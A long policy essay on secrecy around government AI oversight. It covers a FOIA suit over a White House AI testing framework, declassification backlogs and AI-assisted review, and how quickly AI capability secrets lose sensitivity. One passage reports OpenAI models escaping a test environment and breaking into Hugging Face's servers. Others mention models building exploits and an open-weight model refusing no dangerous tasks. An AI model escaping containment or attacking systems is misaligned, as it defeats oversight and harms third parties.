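Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, filed FOIA requests with four agencies on August 7. It asked for the framework's text and legal authority, and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate on software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

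The agencies' first responses were not promising. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury didn't acknowledge the requests. The Office of Science and Technology Policy replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment, so the group had to paste the text into an email. The National Cyber Director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

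That office had a backlog of 239 requests in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). In the following quarter it processed 110 requests, received 13 and had 144 left (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). At that pace it would have cleared the backlog by about November. An ordinary response might therefore have taken only a few months, though a request involving several agencies and classified material could easily take longer.

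Protect Democracy sued on September 1, three days before the normal deadline for three of the agencies. It could sue that early because FOIA allows a separate challenge when an agency refuses to expedite a request or doesn't decide on that within 10 days. The group asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

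### Would an ordinary response come too late?

Deana El-Mallawany, who oversees Protect Democracy's AI work, told the court under oath that ordinary FOIA processing routinely takes "many months or longer" (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). El-Mallawany argued that by the time the records arrived, the policy debate would be over and the programs might have changed or lapsed.

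The group gave the court three main reasons for urgency. First, the clearinghouse relied on legal protections for companies that share cyber information, and these were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them. Second, new frontier models were coming out every few weeks or months, and each was a new occasion to apply the undisclosed rules, so information about them could go stale "within weeks". Third, there was an ongoing debate about testing. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but they could not check whether the government's framework tested for that kind of failure.

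Courts have accepted similar arguments before. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites orders that sped up the release of records about the census before the count closed, an impeachment before the trial ended, and White House visitors before midterm elections. The brief concedes that such orders are uncommon, and its examples were chosen to help the plaintiff.

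The argument about the clearinghouse fits these precedents well, because Congress faced a specific deadline. The argument about the framework goes further than the examples in the brief. In those cases the records would lose much of their value after a particular event, but according to the complaint, the urgency about the framework "does not depend on any single date". If a court agreed that the pace of AI development was enough, a large share of requests about frontier AI would presumably qualify for faster processing. That seems reasonable given how quickly the models change.

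The parties agreed in September, so the court apparently didn't have to settle the point. In a joint report on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the clearinghouse terms companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

### All 60 pages withheld

On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office sent the answer for all four agencies. They had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each record and the grounds for withholding it:

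| Records | Pages | Stated grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | Classified; protected by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; privileged |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privileged |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | Classified; protected by the same act; confidential commercial information |

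The letter justified the classification claim by predicting "grave damage to national security", which falls between the tests for Secret and Top Secret. This may just be loose drafting, but it leaves the actual level unclear.

The government has a decent case for withholding the messages. They name organizations with early access to powerful models, which could make those organizations targets, and the government says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

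The case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The June order had already made the 30-day access period and the use of trusted partners public, so it is hard to see how releasing a sentence that repeated them would cause damage. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects cyber information that companies share, but the framework is a government document that officials showed to companies. The privilege claim covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The protection for deliberation normally applies to documents that come before a decision, but the White House had said the framework was complete. Some part of it might still reveal a classified threshold or a real weakness, but the agencies could black out that part.

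The only record the government cited on legal authority was the draft executive order, which it withheld because it included discussion with Justice Department lawyers. The index listed nothing on the terms for joining the clearinghouse.

### Can an agency classify a record after someone requests it?

Section 1.7(d) of the White House's 2009 order allows an agency to classify information after receiving a FOIA request for it, if the agency has not already officially released that information. The same conditions apply as for reclassifying information after its declassification date has passed, including a separate decision for each document and the involvement of a senior official.

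Whether the extra conditions apply to the framework depends on when officials classified it. If they marked it on July 31, the conditions don't apply, and the official who spoke to Axios a few days later was either mistaken or talking about something else. That official said "things" were unclassified but did not expressly describe the document's markings. If the framework was still unclassified when the request arrived on August 7, a senior official had to be involved in changing its status. Either is possible, because Bot Mutiny's account gives the date on the document but not the date it was classified.

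The 28 messages raise the same problem. If officials sent any of them as unclassified email and an agency classified them only after the request, the agency had to decide on each one separately. Those dated after August 7 could have been classified from the start.

Showing the framework to companies in a closed meeting probably doesn't count as releasing it to the public. If it did, and the framework had once been classified, the stricter rules for reclassifying released information would apply. The agency head would have to approve the reclassification personally in writing, and the agency would have to be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which would be difficult after so much press coverage.

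The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information in order to "prevent or delay" the release of material that doesn't need protection. A judge could reject the classification claim if officials had broken either this ban or the rules on late classification, because FOIA exempts only properly classified information. But Protect Democracy would still have to defeat the other two grounds for withholding the framework, and an agency that had skipped a step might be able to redo the classification correctly.

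The rule on late classification would also apply to a state AGI project. If the journalist asked for the March 2027 memo, officials could try to classify the paragraph about the refused delay, even if the director had left it unclassified. They would have to identify some damage to national security from releasing it and involve a senior official.

As of November 6, 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the AI records. The Appeals Panel can't hear an appeal about the same information while the lawsuit continues. If a court upheld the withholding in March 2027, the panel would have to wait until March 2029 to hear an appeal.

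## Why do records stay closed after their release date?

Classified records of permanent value from 2001 reach their 25-year date on December 31, 2026, but few of them are likely to be available in a reading room in January. Agencies can exempt some records before that date and refer others to one another for review, the National Archives has to prepare whatever is left before researchers can see it, and each of these jobs has a queue.

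### One box on its way to the reading room

A box of 2,000 pages that an Army office filled in 2001 might contain mostly routine memos, but also a State Department cable, a summary of a CIA report and a page about where the Army once kept nuclear weapons.

The Army will want to finish its review before the 25-year date. Slides from the Department of Defense (2024) describe the order in which a reviewer works. She starts with markings, such as those for nuclear or NATO information, that can remove a document from the process. She then looks for other agencies' secrets, including unmarked nuclear and intelligence information, and checks the rest against her own department's exemptions. A single keyword can be enough to decide whether some exemptions apply. Others depend on context, so she may have to read several related documents to decide on one paragraph.

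Reviewers find nothing to withhold on most of the pages they read. The National Declassification Center opened 92% of the first 18 million pages it reviewed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*.

If a page contains a secret, blacking out a few words takes much longer than rejecting the whole document. The CIA wrote in a declassification plan that limited resources were pushing it toward a "pass-fail system", in which a document is either fully released or fully withheld. It had reviewed nearly 97 million pages between 1995 and 2006 and released 30 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Foresees Reduced Declassification, New Loopholes*. Some of the remaining pages presumably contained only a few sensitive words.

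The Army can't decide whether to release the cable, the CIA summary or the nuclear page. It has to refer them to the State Department, the CIA and the Department of Energy, whose reviewers also have their own records to read. The order allows up to three years for a referral, and a document containing several agencies' secrets can't be released until the slowest agency finishes its review.

The National Declassification Center also checks whether the Army sent the right documents to the right agencies. A missed referral could make a CIA secret public, and an unnecessary one adds to another agency's queue. Before the center opened, the same records often went through review several times, which its director, Sheryl Shenberger, called a "merry-go-round" that records could never get off (quoted in Price, 2012, *NARA*).

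Finally, archivists take out the documents that are staying closed and list the rest. Researchers can then ask for the box, but it usually isn't online.

### How many people do this work?

For fiscal year 2024, agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff. Only 390 worked on automatic declassification, while 539 handled FOIA requests and 97 mandatory declassification reviews. The rest did smaller jobs such as court cases and checking former officials' manuscripts.

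FOIA work will probably take more of reviewers' time. OGIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the federal FOIA ombudsman, found that the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, while their backlogs grew by 27%. Requesters can sue over late answers, so a short-staffed agency has good reason to move reviewers from old records to new requests.

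There is no reliable figure for what the classification system costs. The Oversight Office asks agencies what they spend on it, but their answers vary too much to be useful. Reported spending on security clearance investigations, for example, fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024. The office can't tell whether agencies changed their spending or their accounting. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which has a more basic funding problem, told Congress that "stable, dedicated funding" would help it do its job.

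The National Declassification Center's recent output is modest. It finished just under a million pages in the first half of 2025, with 304,179 from January to March (National Declassification Center, *New Records Released 2025 Second Quarter Release List*, 2025) and 664,527 from April to June (National Archives, *NDC Release Lists*, 2025).

The number of pages waiting is harder to determine. The Oversight Office's reports used to count the pages that agencies had reviewed and declassified, but the one for fiscal year 2024 counts staff instead. In late 2019, Congress required the Defense Department to explain how it would reduce its backlog and use new technology to do so, but provided no new money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Must Produce Plan for Declassification*. Congress wanted the report in early 2020, but it came out in October 2021.

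### What happened to the 400 million pages?

In 2010 the National Declassification Center started on a backlog of 400 million pages, which President Obama had told it to clear by the end of 2013. According to the center, he wanted the declassified pages to be available to the public by then. After 18 months the center had finished less than 5% of the backlog.

The center later put the backlog at 357 million pages. Price (2013), in *New From NARA*, gives its progress up to June 30, 2013, six months before the deadline:

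| Stage | Pages | Share of the backlog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessed | 357 million | 100% |
| Quality check of referrals finished | 278 million | 78% |
| All processing finished | 118 million | 33% |

The center had dealt with anywhere from a third to all of the backlog, depending on which stage is counted. Government Executive (2013) reported in a headline that officials had "assessed" 80% of the documents, which seems to be the figure for the quality check. The same article described the center as on schedule to determine by the end of the year which pages were suitable for release. That was an easier goal than the President's, because determining that a page is suitable for release doesn't make it available to researchers.

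Still, the center finished 118 million pages in three and a half years, or about 34 million a year. At its early 2025 pace, it would finish about 2 million a year. The two counts may not cover exactly the same work, and the earlier effort could use reviews that agencies had already done. But the difference is so large that the deadline and White House attention probably mattered a lot.

### The September 11 records

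The 9/11 Commission compiled nearly 570 cubic feet of records. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025) reported that a large percentage of them were still classified at the National Archives. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission, has said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified.

The Declassification Board concentrated on two small sets of these records. One was a 7,000-word summary of what the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence report for the president and senior advisers, contained about al-Qaeda and related subjects in the three years before the attacks. The other consisted of 17 records of interviews with the President, the Vice President, senior officials and experts.

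The Public Interest Declassification Board spent nearly two decades trying to get these records opened, although the summary takes only half an hour to read. In 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Board recommended to the President that September 11 records be released. It took the summary to the Appeals Panel in 2022 and wrote to the President again in June 2026. The National Security Council then told the panel to review the records, and the summary came out on September 11, 2026, according to the Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026).

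The release also included interviews with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer. A redacted account of the interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney had been public since 2022. The Board lists interviews with Bill Clinton and Al Gore among those it sought, but not among those released.

The CIA published several dozen of the daily briefs themselves on the same day. The Associated Press's *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026) reported that many were redacted to hide sources, and that they didn't appear to reveal anything new about how the attacks were planned. Some of the warnings were specific, though. In September 1998, a briefer wrote that al-Qaeda might fly an aircraft packed with explosives into an American city.

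The 25-year rule explains little about the timing. That 1998 brief was due for declassification on December 31, 2023, unless an exemption covered it. The commission worked from 2002 to 2004, so under the same rule its summary and interviews would not be due until the end of 2027 at the earliest. All of the records came out on the anniversary, which was late for some and early for others.

The less famous records are a better test of the rule. ClearanceJobs reported that Ezra Cohen, a vice chair of the Board, warned at a public meeting in January 2026 that the September 11 records were on track for a delay at least as bad as that of the Kennedy assassination records. His warning now looks too pessimistic for the two sets that the Board put first. But those sets needed a letter to the President, an instruction from the National Security Council and a line-by-line review by several agencies,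 and that process is not realistic for 570 cubic feet of paper. The Board was also still planning to map where the government keeps its September 11 records.

### A history series with a 30-year deadline

Even small, carefully chosen sets of documents can be slow to get through review, which suggests that the number of pages is not the only problem. One example is the State Department's documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. A 1991 law requires the department to publish, within 30 years, a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" record of major foreign policy decisions. Other agencies are supposed to finish their declassification reviews within 120 days.

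In 2025 the department published two full volumes and three chapters of a third. The volume on the START I arms treaty covers events up to 1991, so it was about four years late. The other full volume, on national security policy under Ronald Reagan, runs to 1988, and the chapters, on Western Europe and Canada under Jimmy Carter, stop at 1980.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States* (2026) counts 46 volumes in declassification review, 25 of which have been there for at least five years. At two full volumes a year, publishing them all would take 23 years. The series has over 300,000 documents in more than 550 volumes, or roughly 550 per volume, so the 46 volumes might hold about 25,000 documents, which a modest team could read in a year.

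The department says that many reviews take a decade or more, and it mostly blames referrals to other agencies, which give the history volumes lower priority than FOIA requests, lawsuits and special projects. Their guidance is often out of date, so reviewers make overcautious decisions that the historians have to appeal. Reviewers are also slow to release old information about the military use of nuclear weapons, even when the technology is obsolete or the government has already declassified the information.

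One disagreement can hold up a whole volume. In 2016 the government effectively stopped acknowledging historical covert actions in the series, which stalled volumes on several administrations. The government has made some sensible fixes, none of which required new technology. The National Security Council acknowledged seven covert actions in 2025 under a new procedure, and agencies started to review the records only after that. The department has also begun to publish single chapters as they clear, and quarterly meetings with the Defense Department have made its reviews faster and better.

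### Can AI do the reading?

The State Department has also run the best-documented test of AI in declassification. It began in October 2022 with diplomatic cables, which suit software because they have a fairly uniform format and were digital from the start. The department also had years of human decisions to train on. According to Jeffery Charlston, who heads the department's review program, the team trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then compared its decisions about cables from 1997 with the reviewers' own (Perspectives on History, 2023).

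The model scores each cable from 0 (similar to cables that reviewers declassified) to 1 (similar to cables they withheld). *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts cables scoring below 0.10 in a pile to declassify and those above 0.90 in a pile to withhold, and leaves the rest for a person to read.

On the 1997 cables, 99.29% of the model's decisions to declassify were correct, as were 81.43% of its decisions to withhold. Government Executive (2023) reported that the model agreed with reviewers overall on around 96% of more than 78,000 cables.

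The department then used the model on all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. This took 20 minutes of computing time, compared with about a year for the review team. The model put 72,891 cables in the pile to declassify and 1,427 in the pile to withhold, and left 47,218 undecided. Reviewers checked a sample of the first pile and all of the second. After the team retrained the model on the results, the undecided share fell from 39% to 8%, and reviewers did another round of checks:

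| Check | Model's choice | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| Before retraining | Withhold | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| After retraining | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| After retraining | Withhold | 405 | 58.1% |

The last figure looks very poor, but Stehle and colleagues attribute it to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and say that the problem went away once the department reminded them of the policy. If so, reviewers' mistakes could affect the other figures too, because reviewers supplied both the training data and the answers against which the department checked the model. Agreement therefore shows how well the software imitates reviewers, and if they were too cautious in 2020, the model will be too.

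People had to read only about 20% of the 1998 cables. The model cost about $400,000 to develop, according to Federal News Network. By June 2024, the State Department had used it on 450,000 cables, according to its *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the department eventually decided that 98% of the 1998 cables contained nothing it needed to protect. If it had released every cable unread, it would have been right about 98% of the time.

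Opening every cable would have exposed about 2,400 that the department chose to withhold. Instead, the department accepted the model's decisions on about 97,000 cables without a person reading each one. If reviewers would have disagreed with 0.5% of those decisions, as in the second check, the department cleared roughly 500 cables that a reviewer would have withheld. That is far fewer mistakes than opening everything would have caused, and reviewers working alone would also have made some.

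The results cover only the State Department's own secrets. If a cable quotes a CIA report, the CIA still has to decide whether to release that part. Charlston wrote that the software had trouble with other agencies' information, and in June 2024 the department was still working on a model to handle referrals. So far, AI has sped up the reading much more than the referrals that hold up the history series.

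### The Pentagon and CIA tools

The Defense Department has taken a different approach with the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland. The software uses a separate model or search for each exemption, rather than giving each document a single score, and highlights the passage that triggered it. In a demonstration on records about the Vietnam War, one rule searched for Agent Orange or napalm and another for references to neutral countries.

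A reviewer can see why the software picked out a paragraph, and when an exemption expires, someone can change its rule without rebuilding the system. But the department also wants to use keyword lists to apply some exemptions automatically. A rule like the one for Agent Orange would catch harmless memos about veterans' health along with any real secrets.

The 2024 demonstrations used unclassified data and came with no error rates. By May 2025, ARLIS was testing its models on real data, according to the Declassification Board. In late 2026, the Board discussed a briefing from ARLIS and the Air Force on a tool called the Automated Classification Management Environment, according to the Board's blog post *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026).

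The CIA has been interested in automation for longer. It funded three pilot projects at the University of Texas, in which software reviewed documents first and recommended to human analysts what to release or redact. The pilots persuaded Board members and National Archives leaders that some automation was possible, according to Nextgov's *IT tools can help declassification backlog, but is there funding?* (2015). Ten years later, the CIA showed the Board several tools at its headquarters. The briefing was classified, so outsiders can't use it to compare the CIA's error rates with the State Department's.

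These tools would be much more useful if they worked together, since one document can contain several agencies' secrets. The Sensible Classification Act of 2023 requires the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer to research technology for classification and declassification, in consultation with the Public Interest Declassification Board and others. The research must cover how agencies could use such technology in an "interoperable and federated" way, according to the Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification and FOIA* (2024). For example, the State Department's software could recognize a CIA secret in a cable and pass it directly to the CIA's software. A research requirement is a fairly weak start, because the agencies would still have to agree to trust one another's tools.

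### Which mistake is worse?

A reviewer who wrongly releases a record might expose a source or a weakness in a weapon. She can't undo the release, and her agency can probably trace the mistake to her. If she wrongly withholds a record, there is usually no visible damage, and nobody outside the agency knows what they are missing. At the Board's January 2026 meeting, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, described how this affected her training: "You never want to be the gal who underclassifies."

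Some caution is reasonable, but it can keep many harmless records closed. If an agency considers a wrongful release 99 times as harmful as a wrongful withholding, it should withhold any record with more than a 1% chance of being sensitive. About 99 out of every 100 records just above that threshold would be harmless.

The State Department's system avoids unnecessary withholding fairly well. The team deliberately set the model to err toward withholding, but a person checks every cable it flags and catches most of the mistakes. Without that check, nearly a fifth of the model's withholdings in the 1997 test would have been mistakes, and the public could not have found out which.

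Other uses of AI might not include such a check. Dent (2026) warned in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that using AI on FOIA requests could lead agencies to withhold even more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has spent more than a decade litigating such requests for journalists, proposes sorting the work by risk. He considers it low risk to let AI acknowledge requests or remove duplicates, and high risk to let it make the decisions at the core of FOIA. In 2024, members of a federal advisory committee called on the Justice Department to issue guidance on AI in FOIA work, but the department had not done so as of September 2026.

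People usually defend overcautious review by saying that someone can open the record later. This defense works reasonably well for a diplomatic cable that historians will still want in 2040, but poorly for the March 2027 memo if the safety reviewer's objection was mainly useful to people deciding what to do about the next few models.

### The savings may not last

The number of records due for review is growing fast enough to use up the time AI has saved reviewers. The State Department expects to review more than 650,000 cables a year by 2030. If people still have to read 20% of them, they will read 130,000 cables a year, more than the entire 1998 collection.

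Email will be harder to review than cables. The number of classified emails doubled every two years after 2001 and passed 12 million in 2018, according to FedScoop. Those from 2018 are due for release in 2043. Reading 20% of them would mean reading 2.4 million emails, about 20 times the number of cables from 1998. To read no more than they did for the 1998 cables, reviewers could read only about 0.2% of the emails. If the model opened the rest with the same 0.5% error rate, it would release roughly 60,000 emails that a reviewer would have withheld. The number could be higher, because emails and their attachments are much less uniform than cables.

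The presidential libraries have the same problem. State Department reviewers can handle at most 8 million pages a year, or just over one terabyte of data. The Clinton library has about 4 terabytes of digital records, the George W. Bush library has 80, and the Obama library has 250. The department won't have to review all of that, but reviewing even a tenth of the Obama collection by hand would take more than 20 years.

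Better AI should help a lot here. The State Department's figures come from a simple classifier built in 2022 and 2023, and Charlston said the algorithm doesn't understand what it sorts. The models of late 2026 are far more capable. They could, for example, search for what the government has already released on a subject, a task that takes a great deal of work for the history series. By 2052, when the March 2027 memo is due for release, having AI read it will probably cost almost nothing.

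The memo could still be delayed if it mentions a National Security Agency test and a foreign intelligence report, because the project would have to refer it to other agencies however fast its software was. Agencies can shorten that wait without AI by waiving their review of some kinds of information. Charlston lists such waivers among the State Department's earlier reforms, along with a risk-based approach that more than doubled the productivity of its paper reviews. A state AGI project and its partner agencies could agree on similar waivers in 2027, while the people who know which details matter are still in their jobs.

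## How long does information about an AI system stay sensitive?

Waivers like these are safe only if officials in 2027 can predict which details will still be dangerous when someone opens the file. A record's sensitivity on a given date is the harm that disclosing it then would do. It depends mainly on how likely an adversary is to lack the information and how much damage they could do with it.

Suppose that in March 2027 there is a 90% chance that rivals don't know the project's training method, and that learning it would do 100 units of damage on an arbitrary scale. The expected harm from disclosing it is 90. If by 2030 the chance has fallen to 20% and better methods have cut the damage to 10, the expected harm is 2. For the name of an agent inside a rival lab, both numbers could easily be the same in 2030 as in 2027.

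Sensitivity also depends on who the adversary is. A rival government may already know something that would be new to a criminal gang, so information can still be harmful even if one sophisticated rival has it.

Well before modern AI, officials were arguing about how long secrets last. In 1970, a task force of Pentagon science advisers concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and that others might well know it within one year, according to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

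### How quickly do public models catch up?

Nobody outside government can measure how long a classified AI secret lasts. The best available substitute is the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Once they do, anyone can download the capability, and the release cannot be undone.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of major open-weight models by the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI capability. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. The lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. On a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in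 early 2026.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which is closer to what a government would want to classify. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the underlying scores come from only a few tests.

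The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, gets a similar figure with a different method. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

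AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, could build complete software attacks on its own, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

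The best closed models have improved since then. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. By December 1, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model had failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy, and that the newer model's median attempt cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error made the test somewhat easier than planned. Even so, a secret April assessment of what AI could do to a company's network would have been badly out of date by December.

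Capabilities also get much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At the average 13-fold rate, work that cost a state AGI project $1 million in March 2027 would cost about $6,000 in March 2029. Messier work may not get cheaper as fast, because the estimate comes from five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*).

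### Twenty-five years is 300 months

The 25-year rule can keep a record classified for 300 months. This is how many times each gap would fit into that period, and into the 10-year default:

| Gap between closed and open-weight models | 10 years (120 months) | 25 years (300 months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months (Raschka, general capability) | 40 | 100 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, general capability) | 30 | 75 |
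| 7 months (Barry, cybersecurity) | 17 | 43 |

These ratios make 25 years look absurd, but they have some important limits.

These figures cover only models that the public can use, and a secret project could be further ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), so for a while the public couldn't use the best model. A state project might keep its models to itself for years. If it were three years ahead of the best public closed model, and open-weight models were another seven months behind that, open-weight models would match the project's after 43 months. Twenty-five years would still be about seven times too long. The rule would be about right only if the project had a lead of more than 24 years.

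A secret model would also be harder to copy. Developers who are behind can train their models on a public model's answers, but they can't do this with a model that only the project's staff can use. And open-weight models may be further behind than they look, because developers can tune them to well-known tests. *How Far Behind Are Open Models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts them eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. At ten months, the 25-year ratio falls to 30.

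The most serious limit of this comparison is that a developer can match a rival's capability without knowing the rival's method. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the score of Claude Fable 5.1 within about two months, but that doesn't mean Moonshot knows how Anthropic trained its model. The comparison is good evidence that other developers soon match a new capability, but much weaker evidence about how long training methods stay secret. It has no bearing on whether disclosure would endanger a spy.

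### Capability scores and training methods

A project's capability scores are safe to release once public models reach the same level, which will almost always happen. Until then, a rival could learn from the scores how far behind it is and spend more as a result.

Governments and companies often publish such results much sooner. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 13 and published on December 1. In August OpenAI disclosed a possible "Critical" hacking capability, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. CAISI, the American testing center, wrote in an assessment that the earlier GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Anyone in Beijing could learn from that assessment roughly who was ahead. If publishing such results was acceptable for commercial models,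 the case for hiding a state project's scores for decades is weak.

Training methods stop being sensitive when rivals have found them independently or have something better. Both are likely within a few years, but outsiders can't easily tell when either has happened. An official can look up whether rivals have matched a model's scores, but finding out whether they have matched its method takes technical expertise and possibly espionage.

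The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, argues that most or all frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the general technical metrics of AI. It wants companies to publish more of these metrics, but not new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. That distinction seems sensible, though what counts as a new breakthrough changes every few months.

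Keeping information classified until the method is published would be too strict. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, but companies now disclose much less, and a whole industry can use a method that nobody has published. Records of failed experiments may stay useful for longer than records of successful ones, because competitors can often guess what worked by studying the product but may spend months repeating experiments they don't know have failed.

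### Weights and test questions

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone remove its safeguards and run copies that nobody can monitor. The release would do little harm once freely available models could already do every dangerous thing the old model could. Freely available models should match most of a 2027 model's abilities within a few years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

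Comparing general scores wouldn't be enough, though. A state project might train its model for a task that no public developer works on, such as breaking a particular country's codes. It might also train the model on intelligence reports, and models can repeat passages from their training data. An archivist can black out a paragraph of a memo, but it is much harder to remove one fact from a model's billions of weights and to check that it is gone. Some weights might therefore never be safe to release, even when the model is obsolete.

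Test questions are sensitive because developers can train on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score then means very little. They become safe to release when testers stop using them. This can happen quickly with AI, since a test that every new model passes is no longer much use. But testers have a good reason to keep old questions. When AISI compared open and closed models, it used only 70 of its 96 hacking tasks so that the results would be comparable with earlier ones. An agency that wanted a long record of progress could put off retiring a test almost indefinitely.

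A project could publish a model's test scores, a description of the test and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions secret.

### Flaws in software and dangerous biology

A security flaw becomes safe to describe when the people at risk have installed a fix, not as soon as a fix exists. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model worked backward from the fixes and built attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. An agency that released its file on a flaw as soon as the manufacturer announced a fix could give attackers the same opportunity.

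Browsers usually get updates fairly soon, but a power station might run the same control software for decades, and nobody may ever fix a flaw in a weapon that is too expensive to replace. Flaws in such long-lived systems could reasonably stay secret past the 25-year rule's deadline.

However, secrecy protects an unfixed flaw less each year, because attackers' models get better at finding it. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and attackers can now download a model with similar skills. As early as June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. If so, an agency that knows about a flaw should quickly tell whoever can repair it, even if the public has to wait.

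Dangerous biology is the best counterexample to the claim that AI secrets quickly stop being sensitive. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and deliver, and some pathogens may never have a good one. IFP notes that current models can design working viral genomes and are much better than human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. It suggests that some of these fields could be "offense-dominant", meaning defenses can't arrive in time.

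Public models are catching up in biology too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and hacking tasks, and that the model refused none of the dangerous tasks. A government's old findings can still be worth protecting, because they may show which ideas work. A public model might suggest 50 ways to alter a virus, most of them useless, and a laboratory report confirming that one of them works would save an attacker a great deal of trial and error.

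If a report finds that an AI model gives serious help with pathogens, its details may never be safe to release, but the general conclusion could usually come out right away.

### Intelligence on rivals

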